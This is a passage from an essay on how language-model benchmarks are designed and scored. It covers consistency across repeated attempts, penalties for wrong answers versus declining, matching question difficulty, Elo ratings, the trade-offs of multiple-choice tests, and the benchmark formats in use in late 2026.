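It is fairer to ask every model for a solution that justifies its answer, and to grade only that solution. A model may solve a problem correctly with very sparse notes, and marking those notes would penalise it for its style. A program should check solutions where it can, because a grader with a rubric provides weaker evidence, as Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge, and automatic graders accept many flawed proofs.

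### Repeated attempts and knowing when to stop

If models get one attempt at each problem, a model that always solves the same half of the problems will score about the same as one that has an even chance on every problem. With four attempts at each, the first model will succeed all four times on 50% of the problems and the second on only about 6%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of reliability with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, written in families of four related versions. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every family, but on average they succeeded every time in only 85.8% of families. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at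 least one success was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share with success every time.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four attempts right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the best models' errors look more like occasional slips than signs of a fixed set of questions they can never answer.

The choice of measure changes the gap between two models enormously. The table assumes independent errors.

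| Measure | Model right 97% of the time | Model right 66% of the time | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of four attempts | 100% | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| A single attempt | 97% | 66% | 31 |
| All four attempts | 88.5% | 19.0% | 69.6 |

Which of these gaps matters depends on whether anyone will check the results. If someone can check them and discard the failures, as with a computer-checked proof, it is enough for at least one attempt to succeed, but if nobody will check, every attempt has to succeed.

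In the second kind of task, it helps greatly if the model declines when it can't find the answer. Ordinary multiple choice discourages declining, because a wrong guess loses no points. AA-Omniscience, a free-response test of 3,000 factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones, and gives zero for declining. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with one point added for a right answer and one subtracted for a wrong one. If one model declines the remaining 40 and the other gets them all wrong, they score 60 and 20, although their accuracy is the same.

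When a score combines knowledge with caution, an evaluator should report accuracy separately. Otherwise, readers could mistake a 40-point gap for a difference in what the models know.

### Choosing the difficulty and the scale

The questions' difficulty has to match the models' abilities, because models get similar scores on questions that are far too easy or too hard. On the curve with a slope of 1 that Paquin and Jain fitted to MMLU, the weakest and strongest models would score 5 points apart on the easiest question and 86 points apart on a question halfway between their abilities.

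No single level of difficulty suits every comparison. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, Artificial Analysis reports a hard subset that excludes 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them on all five attempts. Those 30 problems can't separate the seven models from one another, but they might separate them from weaker models. Suppose a leading model solves all 30 and 40% of the hard subset, while a weaker model solves half of the 30 and 10% of the hard subset. The gap between them is 39 percentage points on the full set and 30 on the hard subset.

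Evaluators who have judges compare two models' work often use Elo ratings, which are log-odds in different units. On the usual scale, a 200-point lead means that the judges prefer the higher-rated model's work about 76% of the time. The ratings don't show whether both models did the job well or neither did, so a hospital or company choosing a model also needs to know how many tasks each one completes.

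### The case for multiple choice

A test that met all seven requirements would take a lot of computing time, and for some purposes that time would be wasted. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model took 7 hours to write out its solutions to GSM8K. On the same machine, the model took 13 minutes to complete a four-option version of the test, because it only had to produce a letter for each question.

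A letter is also easy to grade consistently. On the original GSM8K, some models repeated themselves, failed to mark their final answer, or wrote a program instead of solving the problem, and the grading program could not read the result. Smaller models did this more often, so formatting accounted for part of their deficit in free response. Multiple choice avoids these failures, as well as errors by matchers and judges, though some small models have trouble with answer letters.

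Raman and colleagues later used these converted questions, which have other models' mistakes as distractors. Across ten different selections and orders of options, a model's score typically varied by about one point, far less than the differences between models. The multiple-choice scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with scores on the original test. When Zhang and colleagues instead used random numbers near the right answer as distractors, the correlation fell to 0.71, so carefully chosen distractors make multiple-choice scores track the original test more closely.

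A correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, and we can't tell from it whether the gaps between models are the right size. The models were also older and had to choose a letter without reasoning first, and the best scored only 61%. Models that see the options while they reason, like those in Raman and colleagues' study, can exploit them much more.

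For following a single model through training, these objections matter less. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* summarises a 2025 study that converted tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading comprehension to multiple choice. Across eight base models, the converted tests followed the rises and falls of the originals closely and usually identified the better model. They ran up to 35 times faster on average, and up to 176 times faster on some programming tasks. Fraunhofer IIS recommends using them for frequent checks and keeping the full tests for occasional ones. A developer who wants to know whether training is on course can tolerate a distorted scale, as long as the distortion doesn't change much along the way. (It can change suddenly if the model learns to use letters partway through.)

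Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice is worth fixing, although they would rather have models construct and explain their answers. They propose three fixes from education: rubrics for writing better questions, item response theory for finding harder ones, and scoring rules that discourage guessing.

A common rule of that last kind deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, or a third of a mark with four options. If a model answers every question and gets a share p right, its score is

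p − (1 − p)/(k − 1),

which equals the chance-corrected accuracy. The rule therefore changes nothing unless models can decline to answer. Even then, it removes only the reward for blind guessing. A model that rules out two of four options and guesses between the others still gains a third of a mark on average.

To discourage a guess that has probability g of being right, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be more than g/(1 − g) marks, which is more than one full mark when the chance is 50%. With a penalty that large, models would gain much less from eliminating options and guessing among the rest, but their scores would also depend on how well their confidence matches their accuracy. As with AA-Omniscience, differences in scores would partly reflect how readily each model declines to answer when it is unsure.

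### Formats in use in late 2026

Evaluators of the strongest models have largely moved away from multiple choice. As of late November 2026, Artificial Analysis's main index combines nine tests, none of which the company lists as multiple choice. Tests in which the model works with files, code or other software make up 70% of the index by weight. The other 30% comes from tests that require written answers about long documents, factual knowledge and difficult academic questions.

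Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index on 4 September, describing the test as saturated. Its *AI Model Evaluations* now labels MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. The company still runs some multiple-choice tests outside the index, including the ten-option MMMU-Pro.

Developers' own reports have changed less in how they define success. Nwadike and colleagues observed in May 2026 that the leading companies' announcements and technical reports still mostly give the percentage of final answers that are correct. The tests they use include free-response mathematics as well as multiple-choice sets such as GPQA and the successors to MMLU.

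Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions. According to Scale AI, one of its makers, 24% are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. Since the multiple-choice questions have at least five options, blind guessing on all of them would add at most about 5 points to a model's score. That matters mainly when models can answer very few of the questions.

The makers accepted a multiple-choice question only if leading models did no better than chance on it. This should have removed many questions with clues that the models of that time could use, but a stronger model might still find clues in the questions that remain.

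HLE-Diamond, the refined successor, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis classes it as open answer, and a second model checks each response against the reference answer. The test may still include multiple-choice questions, because that method also works when a question's text lists lettered options. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include images. Models that can't read images receive only the text of those questions but are graded on all 1,000, so part of the gap between them and other models comes from the ability to read images.
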